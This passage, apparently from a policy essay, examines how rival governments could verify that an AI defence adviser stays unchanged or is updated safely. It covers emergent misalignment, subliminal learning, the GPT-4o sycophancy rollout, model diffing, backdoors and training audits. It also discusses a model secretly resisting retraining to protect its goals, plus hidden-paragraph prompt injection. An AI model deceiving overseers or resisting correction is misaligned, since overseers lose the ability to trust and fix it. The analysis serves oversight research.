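Even if every check so far succeeds, A may later fine-tune M to make it better at planning supply routes. The new hash would show that M has changed, but not whether its goals have. B can't assume that a small update has a small effect, because a little training on one subject can change how a model behaves on many others.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

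Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with answers that complied, which cost less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The share with the worst rating rose from 1.8 percent to 88.8 percent. The same attack on a small Llama 2 model from Meta took five training steps and raised the share from 0.3 percent to 50 percent.

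Training on harmless data also made the model less safe. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 31.8 percent of the harmful requests, up from 5.5 percent. Adding examples of refusals helped only partly. When Qi and colleagues trained the model on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 91.8 percent, and mixing in 100 refusals lowered it only to 23 percent.

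These models are old, and the tests measured only whether they refused harmful requests. A model can lose that habit without acquiring new goals. Qi and colleagues suggested that safety training changes a model only superficially. B might therefore hope that M's attitude to war is more deeply rooted than a habit of refusing.

### Narrow lessons, broad effects

A discovery in 2025 weakened that hope. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on only insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. For instance, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

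Training on insecure code didn't make every answer misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 20 percent on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't explain the change. One theory is that a model treats its training data as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but there's no reason to expect that of a teacher who writes the same code for a class.

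*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested a version of this theory on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. It identified a pattern of internal activity that was present before any fine-tuning and seemed to carry the bad character. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. If M is similar, B's inspectors could find M's conduct peaceable even though a short training run could give it a much worse character.

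Models differ greatly in how easily this happens. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always behaves badly. If a model deceived in half of its answers before, a shift of 0.425 would raise that to about 71 percent.

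| Model | Average shift over eight behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

A model's size didn't predict its score. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8's result may have a technical cause. Domingues and colleagues used *LoRA*, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on called an *adapter*. In Qwen3.8, the adapter left an important part of most layers untouched. They also trained each combination only once, so another run might give different figures.

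B therefore can't judge M by the average model, but it could run trial updates on its inspected copy to see how easily M changes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict which test questions it will answer badly afterwards. B might be able to use this to decide where to look.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

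To guard against bad data, B could ask to read the training data before A uses it. That would catch insecure code or a collection of war speeches, but a model can also pick up traits from data that shows no sign of them. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, 2026).

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student,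 and students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurs only when teacher and student start from the same model or from models that behave alike. Developers often train one model on another's output, and A would probably meet this condition by producing some of M's new training data with M itself or a sister model. If the sister model had bad goals, B could read every line of the data and find nothing wrong.

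Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. In the open models they studied, it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model, trained under Qwen's standard system prompt, named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers with that prompt and 12.9 percent without it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 result has the same cause.

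Subliminal learning therefore gives B a reason to ask how A trained M, as well as what data A used. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from. B would want A to declare which model wrote each part of the training data.

### A routine update to ChatGPT

In these experiments, researchers set out to cause harm or to see whether it would occur, but in April 2025 OpenAI changed a model's character by accident. After an ordinary update, GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

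OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring those answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they seem to have weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery.

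OpenAI's review missed the model's flattery even though nobody was trying to hide it. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, and the company released the update. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

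Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". "Goals" may be too strong a word for a habit of flattery, but a military adviser that tells ministers what they want to hear could be as dangerous to B as one that favours war. OpenAI made this change while trying to improve its product, and it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of launch. If A updates M as often, B's findings could be out of date within a few months.

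### Changes that a hash misses

Between updates, the weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, so telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them. If user feedback did change the weights, users could quickly teach the model to be racist or make it forget its original training.

Researchers are working on *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning while in use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that draws general lessons from records of a model's use and trains them into its weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes continual learning as a service, so that AI agents can adapt from experience on the job. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford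 Martin AI Governance Initiative) gives the example of a programming assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, it is no longer the model that anyone evaluated. If M learned in this way, its hash might change every hour, and B would have no fixed model to inspect.

B would at least see from the hash that M had changed. But A can also change M's behaviour without altering the weights file, as with Grok's prompt.

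| Change | Does the hash of M's weights change? | What B would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that rewrites the weights | Yes | The new version of M |
| A LoRA adapter kept in a separate file | No | The adapter and its effect on M |
| Continual learning through the weights | Yes, at every update | M's behaviour after each update |
| Notes and memory files | No | The notes and how M responds to them |
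| A very long conversation or case file | No | Everything M has read in it |
| Instructions written by another AI system | No | The messages and the system that wrote them |

An adapter is easy to overlook because it is so small. A layer of M might contain a 10,000 by 10,000 table of weights, or 100 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 leaves those weights unchanged and adds two thin tables, one 10,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 10,000, which hold 160,000 numbers in total. The software multiplies the two tables together and adds the result to the original weights as the model runs. A could retrain M in this way and truthfully report that the inspected file had not changed, so the manifest has to list adapters too.

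Memory could change M's attitude without any error or trick. After a year of disputes, M's notes might hold a long, accurate record of B's bad faith, and M might reasonably become less trusting. Whether that is a change of goals or just learning is partly a matter of definition, but B would face a more hostile adviser either way. There is little evidence on how memory affects conduct. OpenAI saw cases where a user's stored memories made GPT-4o's flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general.

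Other AI systems can affect M more quickly. Suppose A uses one system to divide up work and M to carry out the parts that concern defence. If the first system writes "assume that B will attack by Friday" at the top of each task, this has the same effect as a false briefing. B would therefore also have to examine the system that gives M its tasks.

### Training that resists change

A developer can try to train a model so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Most of this work is on models that anyone can download, because their developers can't control what happens to them afterwards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such models, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. They tried nine attacks on each model, with up to 40 settings per attack, and counted only results where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a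 general test of ability. Their measure of harm runs from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a full and convincing answer to a harmful request. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the attacks.

The strongest protection, a method called TAR, lowered the worst score for one Llama model by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's score on the test of ability from 0.45 to about 0.18. Larger models were no safer. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a 70-billion-weight Llama model to 0.93.

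The defences did better against mild attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps and made only 2 percent of the data harmful, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. On another model, it reduced the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. An attack this mild is closer to an honest update that includes a few bad examples by accident. Such defences might therefore protect M from A's mistakes, but they wouldn't stop A from changing M on purpose.

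Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the original training data and produced models that seemed to withstand more hostile fine-tuning than earlier work had tested. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even if a model resists thousands of training steps, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering also suits B's problem badly. It can leave out a recipe for a pathogen, but a defence adviser has to know about war, and A could not make M permanently peaceable by deleting any set of documents.

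### Comparing the model before and after

Since B has already inspected the old M, it could focus on what the update changed. *Model diffing* compares two versions of a model to find the differences. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method with three steps.

1. Give both versions the same 1,000 passages of ordinary web text.

2. At each of the first 30 tokens of a passage, subtract the old version's logit for every possible next token from the new version's, and list the 100 tokens that rose the most.

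3. Count how often each token appears in the resulting 30,000 lists. The most frequent tokens hint at what the new version has learned.

After training on cake recipes, for example, a model may give the word "cake" a slightly higher probability even in an article about something else. The shift can be far too small to show in the model's answers.

Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what automatic graders of AI answers prefer, and then trained to conceal them. One belief was that graders like recipes with chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. Some teams in a competition to uncover such beliefs had failed after tens of hours of work. A single pass of Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate", which is a useful start for an inspector but leaves up to two thirds undetected.

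B would have particular trouble detecting a change that isn't tied to specific words. B would expect the logistics update to raise the logits for "fuel" and "convoy", but a new readiness to disregard B's losses might not raise the logits for any particular word. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a comparable case. Its two methods found undocumented differences between a preview and a final release of Google's Gemini, but both missed a planted assumption that the user was a woman and instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers.

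*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on a small model with different kinds of backdoors. In 11 of 12 settings, the best method's top ten results included a word that revealed the hidden behaviour. But the researchers could score the methods only because they knew which word to look for, and B would not know. Every method failed against some backdoor or some attempt to evade detection. If A wanted to hide a change, it could run the published methods on its own copy first and give B only a version that passed.

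### Repeating the inspection tests

B could also give the updated M the tests that the old M passed. This is worth doing, but a model can pass them and still behave badly in situations that resemble its new training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when the prompt was about someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was a fishing trip.

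They found the same pattern with insecure code. When they trained GPT-4o on one part insecure code and four parts ordinary helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The figure was 22.3 percent when the model was told to format its answers as code. GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course version, which had looked harmless in the original study, still gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question imitated the course material.

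Further training on good examples reduced misalignment but did not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and honest answers. Under the code-formatting instruction, 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned. B would first have to think of using that instruction, and would then need about 730 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

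B therefore shouldn't rely on a fixed set of questions. After a logistics update, it should write new tests about fuel, ports and convoys, and put questions about war and peace in the same format as the training data. A would have to let B see the data for this. B should also measure each kind of misconduct separately. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the eight standard questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour, most often deception, differed by more than 0.20.

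### Would M protect its own goals?

The discussion so far has treated M as a passive object that A's engineers reshape. But M is a capable system, and if it really wants peace, it has a reason to avoid becoming more warlike. Perhaps a model with established good goals would act to protect them.

Some dispositions survive attempts to train them away. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite an experiment with "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor, in which the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. But researchers had planted that behaviour, and training rarely changes a behaviour that it never triggers. M's attitude to war would influence much of its daily work, so further training would affect it more directly. GPT-4o is a closer comparison. It had been through extensive safety training, and further training on a narrow set of bad code still changed its character.

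M's ability to resist would also depend on how A trained it. In the kind of fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues used, the program supplies both the question and the answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. M writes nothing, so it can't influence the result. When M writes its own answers and the program scores them, it could in principle give answers that score well while keeping its aims. But it would have to recognise a harmful update in time, which OpenAI's staff couldn't do with GPT-4o, although they had designed the update.

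B should also be wary of a model that secretly resists training. Such an M would be deceiving its owners, and B would have to wonder whether it had deceived the inspectors too. If B's inspection had missed a flaw, nobody could easily correct it. A would have even less reason to entrust its defence to a system it couldn't change. M could instead object openly, in a log that both governments read. That would warn B, but A could still go ahead with the training.

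## Should an agreement freeze the model or allow approved updates?

A and B could avoid most of the trouble with later training by forbidding it. Under a *freeze*, A runs exactly the weights that B inspected until the agreement ends. B inspects once and keeps one hash, and any other hash on A's machines is a violation, whatever A's reasons for the change. A and B don't have to argue about how much further training, in logistics for example, has changed M's character. B's experts can also keep testing the inspected copy, and what they learn in the third year still applies to the model A is running.

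A frozen M would quickly fall behind other models in skill, though A can still give it current information by including this morning's reports in a question.

### What a freeze costs

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, expresses ability as a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a party that keeps improving its models gains on a frozen one by a factor of

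2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

in a year. The best public models now reach about 27 hours. A model frozen there would compete a year later with models that manage 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The factor of ten is fairly robust. An earlier estimate by METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, which would make the factor about seven. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which puts the yearly factor between 8 and 13. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affected all models equally would not change the ratio between them.

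The meaning of "tenfold" is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Success at software is also weak evidence of whether M gives good advice on a blockade. The gap would probably affect A first in cyber operations, where the work is software.

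If B also froze its model, the two countries would stay level, but third countries and private companies would pass them both.

A frozen model also keeps its weaknesses. Suppose a hacker finds a paragraph that, when hidden in an intercepted email, makes M follow the hacker's instructions. A could normally train M to ignore it. Under a freeze, the weakness stays in the weights until the agreement ends, and A can only try to filter such paragraphs out. A freeze makes M easier for attackers to study, just as it does for B's experts.

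A's ministers would know that the assistants on their phones were better than M, the system advising them on war, and some would quietly start to consult those assistants. A strict freeze therefore ensures that M hasn't changed, but makes it less likely each month that M is deciding anything.

### An update that both sides sign

The alternative is an *update channel*, an agreed procedure by which A may change M with B's approval. For the logistics update, it could work like this:

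1. A places the training data, the training program and its settings in the sealed room, states what the update is for, and declares which AI model wrote each part of the data. B gets the hashes.
2. A trains M and hashes its progress along the way. Trusted computers in the sealed room then rerun some or all of the training.
3. Inspectors from both sides compare the result with the version it would replace and with the original M. A needs this step too, since OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o began with an update that its own review had passed.
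4. If both sides are satisfied, each signs the hash of the new manifest with its own secret key.
5. A's machines check both signatures before they load the weights, and refuse a file that has only one.

The simplest arrangement uses two ordinary digital signatures, one from each government. A and B could instead share a single key that neither holds in full. In RSA, a common signature scheme, the signer raises the hash *h* to a secret power *d* and keeps the remainder after division by a public number *N*. If A holds one part of *d* and B holds the rest, then

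*h*^(*d*_A) × *h*^(*d*_B) = *h*^(*d*_A + *d*_B) = *h*^*d*.

Each side computes its part alone, and multiplying the parts gives the signature. For a small example, let *h* = 2, *N* = 33 and *d* = 7, and give A the share 3 and B the share 4. A computes 2^3 = 8 and B computes 2^4 = 16. Their product is 128, and dividing it by 33 leaves a remainder of 29, which is the signature. To check it, a machine raises 29 to the public power, 3, and divides by 33 again. The remainder is 2, which matches *h*. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and A and B would have to generate theirs jointly, because anyone who handed out the shares would know *d*.

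A shared key suits machines that can check only one signature. For rival governments, two separate signatures are probably better, because each government can then choose its own signing algorithm and guard its own key.

The signed manifest should carry a version number, and machines should refuse older versions except for one named fallback. Otherwise A could reload a version that both sides had retired because of a flaw, and that version's signatures would still be genuine.

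Signatures can't stop A from running an unsigned model, because the machines are in A's building and A could remove the software that checks signatures. B would then depend on attestation or reruns to discover the unsigned model. B might like its signature to expire, so that M stopped working unless B renewed it, but B could then switch off A's defence adviser in the middle of a crisis. A could hardly accept that, so B's signature on each version it approves has to be permanent.

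### Checking the training run

B will inspect the updated M anyway, but a well-made backdoor can go undetected in any inspection. If B can verify that running the declared program on the declared data turns the old weights into the new ones, then A cannot have written a backdoor into the file by hand.

A verifier can repeat a training step if it has the weights from before that step, the batch of examples, and records such as the state of the random number generator. In *proof-of-learning*, a method from 2021, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model. The verifier then reruns some stretches of training between them, starting with those where the weights changed most, and accepts small differences due to rounding. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in *ReplayAudit* that a dishonest trainer can build up a hidden change while staying within this tolerance. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues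 (2026) add in *OPEN-1B* that such partial checks could miss a backdoor, because a few data points are enough to plant one.

ReplayAudit therefore requires every bit of a rerun to match the original. The trainer hashes a record of each step, saves the full state every few steps, and seals the records before anyone chooses which steps to rerun. Xia and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-weight model trained for 100 steps, with three frauds planted in advance. A random draw picked ten steps. The audit accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the trainer had reported that the weights hadn't changed. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. On models of that size, the method added 13 to 50 percent to training time, nearly all of it from making the chips' arithmetic repeatable.

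The audit also gave more checks to steps where the trainer's own reports showed unusual figures. In tests on a smaller model, this cut the auditing time by 49 and 67 percent when the fraud was a changed learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). When the fraud was skipped updates, which didn't stand out in the reports, the audit took 38 percent longer than if it had chosen steps at random. A would know the rule for choosing steps and could make its reports look normal wherever it cheated.

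Random choice has its own weakness. If the trainer tampers with *k* of *N* steps and the verifier reruns *s* of them, the chance of hitting at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *n*. With 200 steps and 10 reruns, this gives 41 percent for ten bad steps but only 5 percent for one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single bad step, B would have to rerun 190 of the 200.

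*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who aren't allowed to see the weights. AFTUNE has the same limit. It divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and reruns a sample of the blocks in a TEE. Recording the evidence added 11 to 36 percent to training time on models with 8 and 14 billion weights. If the trainer skipped a quarter of the steps, rerunning 5 percent of the blocks would reveal it 87 percent of the time. If the trainer altered a tenth of the weights at one step, rerunning half of the blocks would miss the change half the time.

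For an update like the logistics course, B should have all of the training rerun. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If M uses 100 billion of its weights per token and the course contains 100 million tokens, the rerun takes 6 × 10^19 operations. Sixty-four chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that rate, would need about 40 minutes, plus the extra time for repeatable arithmetic. Commercial customers rerun only a sample to save money, but two governments can afford a complete rerun. They would need sampling only for much larger updates, such as long training in which M writes millions of answers and a program scores them.

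ReplayAudit requires the verifier to use the same type of chip and software as the trainer, which is awkward if the sealed room contains American and Chinese computers. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, a company that builds tools for checking machine learning, removed this requirement for a model with 1.6 billion weights. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every kind of processor and generates random numbers by a rule that doesn't depend on the hardware. Anyone can rerun a training step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get identical bits. Core operations run several times slower, which hardly matters for a 40-minute update, but somebody would have to extend the software to M's size and to Chinese chips.

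If A won't let B's equipment handle the training data, A could offer a zero-knowledge proof, as it could for M's answers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgul, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that a LoRA adapter came from a committed dataset and a declared program. Making one takes 17 to 31 seconds per training step, or five to nine hours for a thousand steps, and checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports about 250 seconds per step for another system, VeriLoRA, on a model with 13 billion weights, which would be nearly three days for a thousand steps.

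Proving a whole frontier training run is much harder. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer hash its intermediate results during the run and later prove only the steps an auditor picks. They estimate that the trainer's overhead could be 2 to 10 percent, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, before the cost of the proofs. Nobody has built this system, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which most leading developers rely on.

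A verified training run can still produce a bad model if the declared data is bad. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude that case. B still has to inspect the resulting model, because harmless-looking data can carry a hidden trait from the model that generated it.

### Vetoes and emergencies

If both parties must sign every update, B can block one by not signing. It has a strong incentive to, because on METR's trend each 3.6 months of delay halves M's time horizon relative to other new models. B could also keep raising technical queries, and nobody could prove it was acting in bad faith. The treaty could treat an update as approved if B doesn't respond within 30 days, but A could then submit forty updates at once so that B's inspectors couldn't review them all in time.

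A better rule would combine the deadline with a limit of one open proposal at a time and require B to name the agreed test that an update failed. If B has a model under the same rules, A can delay B's updates in return, which would probably restrain B more than any panel of experts could. If B has no such model, A's remaining option is to withdraw M from its role, and the treaty should specify how much notice A must give.

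Thirty days is too long to wait if A discovers that someone is manipulating M with the hidden paragraph. A should be free to disconnect a tool or return to the named fallback, provided it tells B at once. Both governments have already approved the fallback, and disconnecting a tool gives M no new power.

Filters are more dangerous. Blocking the hacker's paragraph is harmless, but a filter could also block every report of B's forces standing down, which would push M towards war. A could install an emergency filter without B's prior approval if it sent B the filter's hash immediately and the filter expired after, say, 14 days unless B signed it. A would want to wait a few days before revealing what the filter does, since B might otherwise exploit the flaw before every machine had the patch. Changes to the weights should never qualify as emergency patches, because a rushed training run is the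 kind of update most likely to go wrong.

Switching M off in an emergency is risky, even if it may look like the safest measure, because it leaves A's ministers to decide without M. A government that disliked M's advice could declare an emergency and switch M off just before an attack. B should therefore treat a shutdown during a crisis as seriously as an unapproved update.

### Small steps that add up

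Capping the size of each update is not a reliable way for A and B to limit the risk. A cap on how far the weights may move is easy to check, but that distance is a poor measure of how much the model's behavior changes. Reordering M's units moves the weights a long way without changing its behavior, while a brief fine-tuning run can change a model's behavior on many subjects. A cap on the amount of training data has the same problem, since ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Such caps are useful for deciding which updates get a full inspection, but B shouldn't assume that a small update is safe.

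It makes more sense to cap changes in behaviour. Suppose M recommends striking first in 1 percent of B's test crises, and the treaty lets an update raise that rate by at most half a percentage point. Twelve monthly updates could each obey the rule and together raise the rate to 7 percent. B therefore needs a second limit, measured from the original M:

rate now − rate at first inspection ≤ 1 percentage point.

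This comparison also needs far fewer answers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, B needs about 7,700 answers from each version. Detecting a rise from 1 to 7 percent takes only about 160 from each. Whether a developer is cheating gradually or is honest but has an unnoticed bias in its data, each step could be too small to distinguish from noise, but the total change would be clear to anyone who had kept the original.

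A and B would have to preserve the original M and hardware that can still run it in the sealed room, and B would have to keep some of its test questions secret. Sometimes both governments will want a real change, for instance if the original M turns out to be too trusting of third countries. They could then adopt the new version as the baseline, but only after an inspection as thorough as the first.

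As M improves, the original version becomes a less useful baseline. If a later version can plan a campaign that the original couldn't follow, B has to judge that new ability without any earlier conduct to compare it with.

### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve updates to medical devices that use AI in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a significant change to a device. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software two years later.

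A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The protocol would specify where the images come from, how the company retrains the program, and what accuracy the new version must reach. If the new version falls short, the company can't release it under the plan. A different kind of change, such as using the program to look for tumours, needs a new application.

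The law also limits drift between products. A company can get clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared.

A and B could borrow much of this. They might agree in advance that A may update M's maps, add a language or convert the weights for new chips, with the tests for each written into the treaty. B would still check the hashes and test results, but it couldn't dispute whether the change was allowed. Most disputes over vetoes would then concern unusual updates.

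The FDA's approach fails between rivals mainly because of who does the checking. Manufacturers do the retraining and testing themselves, and the FDA can largely rely on their records because it can inspect factories, seize products and refer liars for prosecution. B has no such power over A. The FDA also gains nothing when a company's product falls behind, whereas B may gain a great deal when M does. Performance is also easier to define for a stroke detector, which has one job and a measurable error rate. M advises on everything from tariffs to war, and the two governments would struggle to specify in advance how to measure its peaceableness.

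### Between a freeze and free updates

A treaty could also keep the weights frozen and let A change something else.

| Option | What A may change | What B has to check | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | Nothing | The hash | The growing gap in ability, and flaws in the weights |
| Frozen weights with a logged memory | M's notes | The log, and M's conduct with its current notes | Most of the gap, and flaws in the weights |
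| Frozen weights with a removable adapter | A small added file | The adapter's training and its effect on M | An adapter can change M's conduct badly |
| Approved updates | All the weights, within caps | The training run, the new version and its distance from the original | Delay, and the limits of a capped update |
| Scheduled replacement | The whole model | Everything, as at the first inspection | The cost of repeated inspections |

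A logged memory is attractive because A can undo it completely. If M failed B's regular tests with its current notes, A would wipe the notes, and M would again be the model that B inspected. The log would have to record deletions as well as additions, or A could steer M by removing every note that reflected well on B. B might also demand a reset just to make M forget B's broken promises, so a reset should depend on a failed test or a fixed date and never on B's request alone.

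Removable adapters share that advantage, since deleting the adapter restores the inspected model. They are also the only updates for which anyone has demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs on models with billions of weights. Adapters are therefore a sensible first use of the update channel, and A and B could practise on a harmless subject before trying a military one.

None of this would keep M level with the best models for long, because METR's trend runs across successive generations of models, many of which developers trained from scratch. To keep up, A would have to replace M regularly. If A did so every six months and each inspection took two months, M would be two months old when deployed and eight months old when replaced. On METR's trend, new models would be ahead of it by a factor of 1.5 at deployment and 4.7 at replacement. Shortening the inspection to one month would reduce the final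 gap to a factor of 3.8, but B would have half as long to decide whether it could trust the next model with A's weapons.

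## Could a rival hide the computers needed for a second system?

Even if B is certain that A runs M unaltered, A may have a second AI system that B doesn't know about. That system would need chips, which A could hide in a building that B has never heard of. A could also use chips in a data centre that B already monitors and leave that work out of its reports.

### Unexplained work at a declared site

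For declared data centres, B can use *compute accounting*, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). A keeps a register of what its chips have done, and B checks it, for instance by having trusted computers rerun some of the work. A then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Power meters give B a separate estimate of total chip use, because busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones.

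Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. The power readings suggest that the chips ran at 40 percent of that rate for six months, or 1.58 × 10^7 seconds. The site could then have done

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7 ≈ 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A's register adds up to only 6.0 × 10^26. The missing 5 percent is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or six months' work for 5,000 chips. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25, according to an estimate quoted by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

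The gap may have an innocent explanation. The accounts would balance if A's programs ran at 38 percent of the chips' top speed instead of 40, since chips use power even while they wait for data. Nobody can yet reliably predict how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster or how much power it should draw, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A could exploit that uncertainty by claiming that its declared work ran less efficiently than it did.

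B would need very accurate accounts to rule out a smaller violation. The accounts would have to balance to within 0.16 percent to keep the unexplained work at this one site below 10^24 FLOP, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that energy measurements may reveal only large violations. Cankaya also expects such totals to be insufficient against covert development, and would use network taps to record what the servers did.

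When B finds a gap, it can demand more reruns from the period in question or use memory challenges to see what the chips are storing. It can also ask A to switch off any chips whose work A can't explain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort at a known site, since a single switch can cut power to every chip there.

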